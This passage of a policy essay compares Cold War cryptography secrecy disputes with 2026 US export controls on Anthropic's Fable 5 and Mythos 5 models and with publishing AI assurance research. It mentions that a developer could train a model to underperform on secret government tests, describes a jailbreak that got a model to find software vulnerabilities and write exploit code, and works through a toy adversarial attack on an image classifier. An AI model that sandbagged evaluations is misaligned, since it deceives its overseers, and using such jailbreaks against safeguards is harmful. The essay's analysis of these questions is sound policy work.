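The rule had gaps, however. Its exception for statutes left laws such as the Invention Secrecy Act in place, and its ban on restrictions did not cover research that a company paid for itself, such as Merkle's at Xerox. The definition of fundamental research left another gap. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that, under the current export rules, research stops being fundamental once the researchers accept restrictions for security or commercial reasons. A funder can therefore take a project outside the exemption by persuading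 the university to sign such a restriction.

Classification has also been awkward to use. Cole Donovan, a former White House official for research security, notes in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026) that the National Science Foundation still has no official who can classify new information, so it must refer anything worrying to another agency, as it promised to do in Adleman's case. Donovan had heard that such reviews almost never happen. A science agency could therefore follow the directive's rule of openness for years without anyone seriously considering classification.

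As of March 2026 the directive was still in force, and the export rules still exempted fundamental research, but the government had added controls on researchers and their partners. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, led funding agencies to ask applicants about their foreign ties and universities to run research security programmes. The National Science Foundation has since restricted awards to people and institutions linked to foreign talent programmes that the government considers malign, and the Pentagon's list of problematic foreign institutions now affects who can get grants. A bill before Congress would bar federal money for fundamental research done jointly with many Chinese universities. University officials had also told Donovan that the Department of Energy was treating almost all basic research as potentially risky. These measures mostly leave publication unrestricted,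 as the 1985 policy did, but they limit who may do the research and with whom, which is a considerable retreat from the openness that the directive promised. Donovan objects that an applicant whom the government turns away still has his idea and may take it to a country that will pay for it.

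## The precedent in disputes over restricting AI, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop letting foreigners use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order relied on export law and also covered foreigners living in the United States. Under a similar theory, Hellman's lecture at Cornell had arguably been an arms export, and opponents of the order soon cited the cryptography disputes.

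Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive computer security work.

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from access to both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

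Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that account is right, the order could not have kept this ability from foreign hackers. The order would also have failed the Corson panel's test, which required that there be no uncontrolled source elsewhere.

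Anthropic was judging its own product. But Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and also thought the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

The government said it had its own evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Press reports had said that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House, but Kessler denied acting on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

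### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner anywhere. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not needed the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

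Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal basis. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. That regulation does not obviously justify excluding civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

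The essay's main objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. Under the current rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only types a question and gets an answer, without seeing the source code or the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The order was easier to justify for any foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since they probably did receive technology.

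The department could answer that foreigners can copy a model without seeing its weights. In a technique called distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. The essay replies that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. That is a good argument about the wording of the rules, but it is less relevant to the danger, because a rival who has copied a model's abilities may have little need for its weights.

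Legal opinion was divided. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's claim to authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the order would fail in court, since judges give the government considerable leeway on national security. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that using a model is not a release of its technology. The department lifted the controls a week later, which presumably left a court much less to decide.

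### The cryptography cases as an argument

The digital rights group EFF had challenged the export rules on encryption software in the 1990s. It now argued that those cases had established that "code is speech", and said that restricting access to AI models raised the same constitutional concerns. It also thought officials could easily abuse export controls imposed without clear standards. Other models with similar abilities had faced no controls, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

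The encryption cases are only a loose precedent for Fable 5. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the text of his program, whereas Anthropic was selling answers from a model whose weights it kept secret. EFF would probably do better to argue that the order interfered with users, who write and receive text through the model.

A closer precedent for the Fable 5 suspension is the 1978 secrecy order on Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler. In both cases the government stopped a commercial product without telling its makers why, and specialists said that others already had the technology. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for the government as one of two readings. On this reading, export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course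 was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Admiral Inman reasoned in much the same way when he approved Nicolai's order.

Stopping first is sensible if it does little harm. Four men in Seattle lost several months and a good deal of money because of Nicolai's order. In 2026 Anthropic said it had to withdraw a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom were using it to protect computers.

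Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security specialists signed it. They worried that AI companies would remove abilities that defenders needed, while Chinese developers and hackers kept theirs. Hellman had made a similar argument for commercial cryptography in 1977. The difficulty is perhaps worse with AI, because a defender and an attacker may both begin by asking for the flaws in a program.

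### How access returned

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to the letter, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had found the safeguards appropriate. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, *Fortune*, 2026).

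Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Those added interruptions partly confirm Moussouris's prediction that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

The company also made four promises:

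- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- to report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and to show officials its reports on threats before publishing them
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry

Nicolai had given the NSA nothing in return for his freedom to sell. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to certain commitments, though the company says some of them continue earlier work. The promise about threat reports is especially close to the 1981 review because it gives officials an early look at a document the company plans to publish, though no right to change it.

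### A voluntary preview of models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government certain models before release. The NSA again has a central role. The scheme broadly resembles the review of cryptography papers but differs in several steps.

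| | Review of papers, 1981 | Preview of models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Authors of papers on cryptography | Developers of AI models |
| What the government examines | A finished manuscript | A working model |
| What qualifies | A paper in a research area that the NSA has named | A model whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set by the NSA's director |
| When | As the author sends the paper to a journal | For up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
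| What the government can ask for | Changes, deletions or delay | Access, and a say in choosing the trusted partners |
| Appeal | A committee of five | None in the order |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None in the order |

People can run a model, which makes it easier to judge than a paper in one important way. In 1981 the NSA could only guess what a foreign government might do with an idea. Officials can now give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. A developer that knows what a test was can repeat it, as Anthropic did with Amazon's findings.

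Under the 2026 executive order, the tests are classified, and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects to a threshold that outsiders can't see, and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Office, which can demand access to models under a published law. Some secrecy may be justified, because a developer who knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them, and the tests might show foreign governments which weaknesses the NSA most valued. But the order gives a developer who doubts the result no appeal like the one authors had in 1981.

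The preview also gives officials time before release, which the NSA wanted in 1981 but did not get. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but companies complained that this would slow them down.

Formally, a developer can refuse as freely as a cryptographer could. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could leave gaps if important developers decline to take part. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

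In 1981, an author could ignore the NSA, whose legal power over papers the Justice Department had already rejected. In 2026, a developer deciding whether to volunteer would have noticed that the government had just issued a directive that made a company withdraw a product within hours. R Street Institute called the directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. That slightly overstates the case, since the directive applied to one company and used a separate law.

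Cooperating did not guarantee protection from government action either. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but it received the letter anyway. Companies may still cooperate because the government is a valuable customer and early access can help them win contracts. Xerox may have made a similar commercial calculation about Ralph Merkle's paper.

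Davida had warned in 1981 that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The cryptography review never did, but the events of June 2026 are better evidence for his worry, though the voluntary order did not cause the directive. Officials could use either approach, and they issued the compulsory directive before they had finished designing the voluntary system.

### Limits on a model and limits on a paper

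The directive and the executive order both dealt with AI models. Neither required scientists to show anyone their manuscripts, and EDUCAUSE, a university technology association, found that the executive order created no new duties for universities.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. When the government changed its mind about Fable 5, it could stop people using the model that evening and let them back in July. Nobody could have recalled the RSA paper once several thousand people had copies. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like the paper, since its developer cannot recall the copies.

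The Harvard essay notes that export law has an exception for software that is already widely available, and suggests that Anthropic might be able to use it. A company that gave its model's weights away might have a better claim to this exception than one that kept them private. John Gilmore relied on the same sort of exemption for Merkle's ciphers in 1989. If the exception works this way for AI, it favors releasing weights openly, which is the hardest kind of release to undo.

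*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines which restrictions on AI models and research would survive a lawsuit in American courts. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with dangers from advanced AI. They want the government to be able to restrict both models and research.

They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model. People write these in a readable programming language, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are different, in their view. A large model may have trillions of them, and nobody explains an idea to a colleague by reading them out. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which the appeals court in Bernstein's case had declined to protect. (His files were source code,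 so the court had little need to settle the point.)

The comparison is reasonable for a company that releases weights so that customers can run a product, but less convincing for a scientist who publishes them so that others can study how the model works. A court might also hesitate to separate a language model's machinery from the text it produces, an objection Mark and Scher themselves raise.

Even if models do have some protection, they expect courts to accept a licensing system with four safeguards:

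1. clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
2. a prompt decision
3. review by a court
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The June directive would have done badly by these standards. The government sent it privately, published no criteria and gave the company no written details of the danger. But a court that saw the directive as an export control on a commercial service might never ask for either.

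Mark and Scher also argue that officials would not have to wait for a disaster. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a dangerous model released to everyone would help such groups in a similar way. But the charity knew whom it would teach, while a developer who releases a model to the public does not know who will use it. In *Edler* (1978), the judges considered the exporter's knowledge important when information also had peaceful uses.

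### Classifying AI research

Restricting a paper would be much harder. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a classification scheme against AI researchers would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Citing national security alone would not be enough, and the government would still have to go to court to stop a newspaper from printing a classified paper. They suspect that company research might get somewhat less protection than university research, but they expect the law to protect both.

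The best precedent for supporters of restriction is the *Progressive* case, in which a judge briefly stopped an article about the hydrogen bomb. The bomb's destructive power was already well known. Mark and Scher admitted in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Later that year, by Anthropic's account, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used a commercial model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. That operation is evidence of how a model can be misused, but to suppress a paper, the government would have to show that the published method would itself lead to such damage. A paper on training methods is usually several steps away from any attack.

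Mark and Scher argue for classification modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. Governments usually regulate after an accident, as the United States did with aviation after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But Mark and Scher do not want to wait for proof of danger, because they fear that a country might not recover from losing control of an AI system more capable than people. They also want to keep dangerous methods from terrorists and valuable ones from rival states.

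They give an example of secrecy that worked. In 1940, before the government had any such system, the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and indicated that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water. They never obtained enough of it for their key experiments.

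This is better evidence for withholding a paper than anything known from the cryptography dispute. But it depended on a German mistake, since a correct measurement would have revealed the secret without American help. The physicists also acted voluntarily, in wartime, against an enemy they all feared. An AI researcher might be less careful to keep a paper secret if an official had classified it against his will.

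Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They accept that much of the science behind the bomb was already public and that building one took enormous industrial resources. By that comparison, a government might do better to restrict chips but not papers. But a better algorithm can also reduce how many chips a developer needs, so a paper could be most useful to a country that could not buy enough of them.

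## Where the comparison with AI assurance research holds and where it fails

Mark and Scher want the government to be able to restrict papers that make AI systems more powerful. Research on AI assurance aims instead to prevent failures. It covers methods for testing AI systems, verifying what they do and giving evidence that they behave as intended, including when somebody attacks them. Publishing it could still help a rival's armed forces, since they also want systems that don't fail.

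*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with encryption and three other technologies. Encryption and AI both have civilian and military uses, and both end up as software or knowledge, which is hard to control. Vermeer therefore treats the encryption dispute as a warning to anyone who hopes to govern AI by restricting code or model weights. His comparison covers generative AI in general. Assurance research needs a separate comparison, because publishing a test can affect a rival very differently from publishing a model.

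### Three kinds of paper

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them and intervening after release. Assurance research draws on all of these areas. Three hypothetical papers about one simple image classifier show how much its results can differ.

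The classifier takes as input photographs of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a weight of +1 or −1, learned in training, and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "lorry". One photograph of a tank scores 40.

An attack paper explains how to fool the classifier. Someone who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a weight of +1 by 0.005, and brightens every pixel that has a weight of −1 by the same amount. Each change takes 0.005 off the total:

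10,000 × 0.005 = 50

40 − 50 = −10

The classifier now labels the image a lorry. No pixel has changed by more than 0.5% of the full range, so a person would see no difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only half a point. Real classifiers are much more complicated, but attackers can fool them in a similar way.

A defence paper explains how to stop this. Changes of up to 0.005 per pixel cannot move the total by more than 50, so the designer can let the classifier answer only when the total is above 50 or below −50, and send all other pictures to a person. The altered tank, at −10, would go to a person, but so would the original photograph, at 40, so the defence also slows down legitimate work.

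The last paper describes how to test a system or stop it safely. Suppose a tester shows the classifier 300 randomly chosen pictures and it gets them all right. If its error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. The paper might also explain how to make a vehicle halt when its camera fails.

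The NSA did this kind of work on its own machines. In his 1981 lectures, Boak describes a cipher machine called GORGON that seemed to run perfectly all day, until an operator noticed that he couldn't hear the usual clunking. He lifted the lid and found no rotors inside. The operator at the other end had forgotten his rotors too, so the messages had been sent unencrypted and were readable on arrival. The agency later required its engineers to work out systematically what each failure would do, and to add an alarm or a backup part where the result would be catastrophic.

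### The NSA's fears applied to AI

The NSA feared that open research would give foreign governments stronger codes, show them that their existing codes were weak, or expose American codes. Wallerstein drew up this list for ciphers, so applying it to AI is an inference.

| The fear | Attack paper | Defence paper | Paper on testing or safe stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival gets stronger systems | Only if the rival can find a fix | Yes | Partly, because tests find faults that it can repair |
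| A rival learns that its systems are weak | Yes | Yes, because the paper has to describe the attack | Yes, if the rival runs the test |
| A rival learns how to defeat the publisher's systems | Yes | Sometimes, if both sides use the same defence | Sometimes, if the rival learns what makes a system stop |

Among AI assurance papers, those that publish attacks are the most like papers on codebreaking. Suppose the American military secretly knows how to fool a rival's drones. If a professor publishes the method, the rival can fix its drones and the military loses its advantage, much as the NSA would lose a source of intelligence if a target fixed its codes. The military's loss is less certain because it might never need to fool the drones, whereas the NSA used its sources every day. In a war, though, the loss could be very serious.

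An attack paper exposes the publisher's own systems less when their owners can fix them quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that publishing flaws in ordinary software often helps because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. They contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The lock researcher knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system.

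AI seems to fall between software and locks. A developer can retrain a model and send out the new version, but it may also be easy to fool. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that language models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks despite significant advances in training. An armed force that rarely updates its equipment would be even worse off, as the NSA was with cipher machines that stayed in service for decades.

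The agency's biggest worry in the 1970s, that professors would educate foreign governments, applies most directly to defence papers. A rival that uses the published method will be harder to fool. But withholding the method would also leave hospitals, cars and power stations in the publisher's own country easier to attack. Vermeer describes how this happened with encryption. Because of the American export limits, some technical standards included an option for weak, "export-grade" encryption, which caused security flaws that lasted for many years. In 2023 researchers found related weaknesses in a radio standard that public safety organisations use around the world.

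Papers on safe stopping carry a smaller, easily overlooked risk. An enemy who knows that a drone turns back whenever its classifier is unsure can protect a tank by bringing the classifier's total to somewhere between −50 and 50, without having to make the tank look like a lorry.

### A rival's accidents

When a foreign ministry improved its codes, the United States lost intelligence and gained almost nothing in return. If a rival's AI becomes more reliable, the rival may fight better, but its systems may also cause fewer accidents, some of which could have hurt Americans. An autonomous patrol boat that mistakes a ferry for a warship could kill people from several countries and perhaps start a war.

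The American government has shared safety technology with an enemy for this sort of reason. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries saw the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

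This precedent fits research on stopping AI systems safely much better than it fits research on defending them against attempts to fool them. A classifier that is harder to fool might help a weapon hit its target, whereas a lock on a warhead does not.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus compares AI companies and countries to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information, and argues that nobody benefits from AI incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the comparison and warns that a few prominent incidents anywhere could make people so uneasy about a technology that they stop anyone from benefiting from it.

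That argument is convincing for airliners and probably for chatbots. It is less convincing for weapons, because a country at war is better off if the enemy's missiles crash at launch. The publisher has a reason to help a rival prevent accidents only if the harm could spread beyond the rival, for example if a missile could hit a neutral ship or cause a false alarm.

### A worked example with invented numbers

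A government that wanted to weigh these effects could use a simple sum:

net gain = own benefit + accidents avoided − rival's gain in effectiveness

"Own benefit" means only what publication adds, since the country could use the result without publishing it. For instance, outsiders may find mistakes in the paper, and local companies may adopt the method. "Accidents avoided" is the harm that the rival's systems would otherwise have done to the publisher's country. The rival's gain is everything that helps it fight, including new ways to fool the publisher's systems.

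All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Paper | Own benefit | Accidents avoided | Rival's gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| Defence | 3 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| Testing or safe stopping | 3 | 4 | 2 | +5 |

The attack paper has a negative total because the rival can use the attack while the publisher is still looking for a repair. The defence paper's total is close to zero, and would fall to −1 if the rival gained 6 instead of 4. For a paper on ciphers in 1977, the figure for accidents would have been roughly zero, so whether the total was positive would have depended on whether the benefit to American banks and companies was greater than the loss of intelligence.

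The sum also has to allow for what the rival would have discovered anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication matters less if an attacker would soon have had the knowledge without it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival would find the attack by itself. Publication then accounts for only 40 per cent of the accidents avoided and of the rival's gain:

2 + 0.4 × (1 − 5) = 0.4

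Publishing the attack paper now does slightly more good than harm. With these numbers, the good and harm are equal when the chance of independent discovery is 50 per cent.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. This is good advice for people who can agree on a common rule. But a government can't make rules for foreign laboratories, so it has to take account of what they are likely to publish.

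They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, partly because many AI attacks exploit ordinary human habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can easily stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

But they were writing mainly about deliberate misuse. In an appendix they consider accidents, where the danger comes from a defect in the technology, so researchers can remove the danger by fixing the technology. Assurance research often tries to do this, so their pessimism seems to apply much better to attack papers than to papers on testing.

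### Who could review the papers

The NSA was well placed to review cryptography papers because its staff knew both the mathematics and which foreign codes they could read. No agency seems to have the same combination of knowledge about AI. The British and American governments have institutes that test AI models, and their staff could judge whether a paper's method worked. But to judge whether it would help a rival's army, they would also need to know which systems that army uses and how those systems fail. An intelligence agency might know some of this, but in peacetime it can learn much less about a classifier inside a foreign missile than about a code used to send messages every day.

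A reviewer today would also have far more to read than the NSA did in 1982, when Wallerstein estimated that cryptography produced fewer than 100 papers a year. AI assurance is clearly a much larger field, though a count of its papers would depend on where one drew the boundary, since much ordinary machine learning research also tries to make systems more reliable. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues alone has 22 authors from more than a dozen institutions, when only a few dozen people did open research in cryptography in 1982.

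The size of a field also matters for voluntary restraint. Vermeer describes how geneticists in the 1970s voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared spreading dangerous microbes. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments. He thinks this worked partly because the community was small and the questions were narrow and technical. Decades later, a larger field with more money at stake debated whether to edit the genes of human embryos. Scientists' public warnings did not stop a Chinese researcher from announcing in 2018 that he had produced the first gene-edited babies.

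AI assurance looks more like the later case. The geneticists were also deciding which experiments to do, and it is easier to agree on that than on which finished results to withhold.

The two fields also differ greatly in foreign authorship. In 1981 Boak complained that the NSA had so far seen "not one word" of unclassified Soviet writing on cryptography. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists now work together more than those of any other two countries. In their data, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it still held that place in 2022, the last complete year.

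If a paper has an author working in China, an American review before publication comes too late to keep the result from China. But American researchers write most AI safety papers without foreign co-authors, so the US government could still delay a good deal of research.

An American rule against papers on attacking classifiers would have less influence over discoveries made in China, and it would not bind the people who invented some of the most important classifiers. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China published deep residual networks, a way of building image classifiers that greatly advanced the field.

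### What a reader can do with the paper alone

Few assurance papers give a reader as much as the description of RSA did.

The attack on the tank classifier requires knowing its 10,000 weights. If a company has published its model, anyone can look up the weights and may be able to run the attack with code released with the paper. A military classifier is presumably secret, so the attacker would have to steal the weights, or build a similar model and hope that an attack on it also worked on the real one, which sometimes happens. An attack paper is therefore most dangerous to systems whose workings are already public.

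Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. This fits the NSA's expectation that Third World governments would learn more from open cryptography than the Soviet Union would. With AI, a smaller country with competent engineers may gain more from reading about attacks and defences than a leading military power, which may be able to find most of them for itself.

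In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI, worried about misuse, held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could have done the same.

Papers on testing usually leave more for the reader to do. A rival who reads them still needs realistic trials, trained staff and commanders who will accept bad news. The NSA found this difficult even with its own equipment. Boak describes how the agency tested a voice encryption device called NESTOR before sending it to Vietnam, and found that it did not reduce the range of a radio. Users there insisted that it did, and they were right. The agency had tested it with perfectly tuned radios, but mechanics in the field had neither the training nor the instruments to tune theirs as well. A rival could make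 the same mistake with AI even after reading every paper on how to test it.

The Corson panel's point about know-how, which did not suit cryptography very well, therefore seems to suit testing.

There are exceptions. Evaluators try to get the best performance from a model so that they don't underestimate its abilities. One technique was to tell a language model to "think step by step", which, as Bucknall and colleagues note, made models significantly better at many tasks. Anyone could copy that instruction in a few seconds. A good test for a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that tools for finding software flaws help attackers as well as the software's owners.

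Partly for these reasons, Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on shared safety procedures or ways to verify claims about AI systems. They see much less risk in tests of whether a model makes false or biased statements.

### Knowledge that works better when others can see it

Some assurance methods are useful only if the rival knows about them. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), states would want to give and receive assurances that their AI development won't threaten one another's security. If a government builds an excellent mechanism for stopping its weapons but keeps it secret, its neighbours have no reason to feel safer.

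The same applies to methods of checking whether a country has kept an agreement, such as measuring how much computing power it used to train a model. If two rivals develop such a method together, one might hide a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance what the sensors could detect.

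Openness carries risks even in AI assurance. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips may also learn how its owner protects it. Cryptography also needed some openness, since two banks can't exchange coded messages unless both know the method, but the NSA did not want to help a foreign ministry check that its cipher was sound.

Other assurance methods work worse once people know about them. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI model that wrote fake news articles and could also help detect them. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to distribute a detection system freely. By the same reasoning, a government could publish how to test or stop an AI system while keeping secret the exact monitor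 it uses to catch attacks.

### The Corson tests

The National Academies panel would have restricted a technology only if it was developing quickly, had military uses, would soon give the Soviet Union a significant benefit, and was not available from foreign sources with weaker controls. Applying these tests today requires replacing the Soviet Union with a modern rival.

AI assurance is developing quickly. An attack on classifiers that pick targets has an obvious military use, and a defence against that attack probably does too. A statistical method for testing any image classifier is less likely to qualify, because the panel wanted either a direct military application or a link to production techniques.

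It is also unclear how soon a rival would benefit. An attack or a defence might help within months if the rival used similar systems, while better testing could take years to affect what its forces do.

Almost all assurance research would fail the panel's test about foreign sources, because so much of the field's work involves researchers in China. The test is harder to apply to a new attack, which at first only its author knows, but the panel applied its tests to whole technologies, not to single papers. If researchers working for the government found a flaw in a particular American weapon, the government could simply classify that result.

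### The case that assurance is capability

The best argument for restricting assurance research is that publishing it could help a rival's military more than publishing a better algorithm would. A general who can't predict what an autonomous weapon will do may keep it in storage. If the rival already has capable AI but can't rely on it, papers on assurance would supply the methods it lacks.

NESTOR shows how much trust can matter. Fighter pilots had to wait up to three-fifths of a second after pressing the button before they could speak, and Boak reports that most of them thought the delay was about three seconds. Many users found reasons not to switch the device on, so its strong encryption didn't protect what they said. The admiral commanding naval forces in Vietnam had to threaten to ground pilots who didn't use it, and he grounded some.

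Research on AI supports parts of the argument. Bucknall and colleagues warn that advances in safety can make a system more suitable for deployment, and that some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers, also improve its performance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not abuse very powerful AI, says that "active shields" would need to be very hard to fool. Such a shield would be a considerable military asset, even if its owner meant it only for defence.

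It is much harder to establish whether a lack of trust is holding back a rival's forces. The rival would be unlikely to disclose it, and a shortage of chips, data or money could have the same effect.

The main reply is that a rival may deploy its systems before they are reliable, as governments under pressure sometimes do. A country that fears losing a war may accept a high risk of accidents. In that case, better testing makes the rival's weapons a little more effective, but also less likely to hit a civilian ferry or start a war by mistake.

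So a great deal depends on what the rival would do without the paper. The invented figures for testing and safe stopping assumed that it would use its weapons anyway, which gave a net gain of 5. Now suppose that it would have kept them in storage. There would have been no accidents to avoid, and since no test catches every fault, using the weapons causes a few that would not otherwise have happened. Count those as −1, and let the rival's gain rise from 2 to 8, because it now has weapons that it would not have used before:

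3 − 1 − 8 = −6

If the publisher puts the probability that the rival would have used the weapons anyway at *q*, the expected result is 5*q* − 6(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. Other numbers would move the threshold, but an official who wanted to suppress a paper on testing would still have to argue that the rival would probably not use the weapons without it.

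The reply is weaker for defence papers. A rival that learns how to stop others from fooling its targeting system gains in battle whether or not it would have used the system anyway, and the publisher gets a smaller reduction in accidents in return. If the NSA's old fear applies anywhere in assurance research, it probably applies to papers on attacks and defences that closely match real military sensors. Those papers are also the easiest to separate from the rest of the field, because the research usually requires access to military equipment or data, which the government can refuse.
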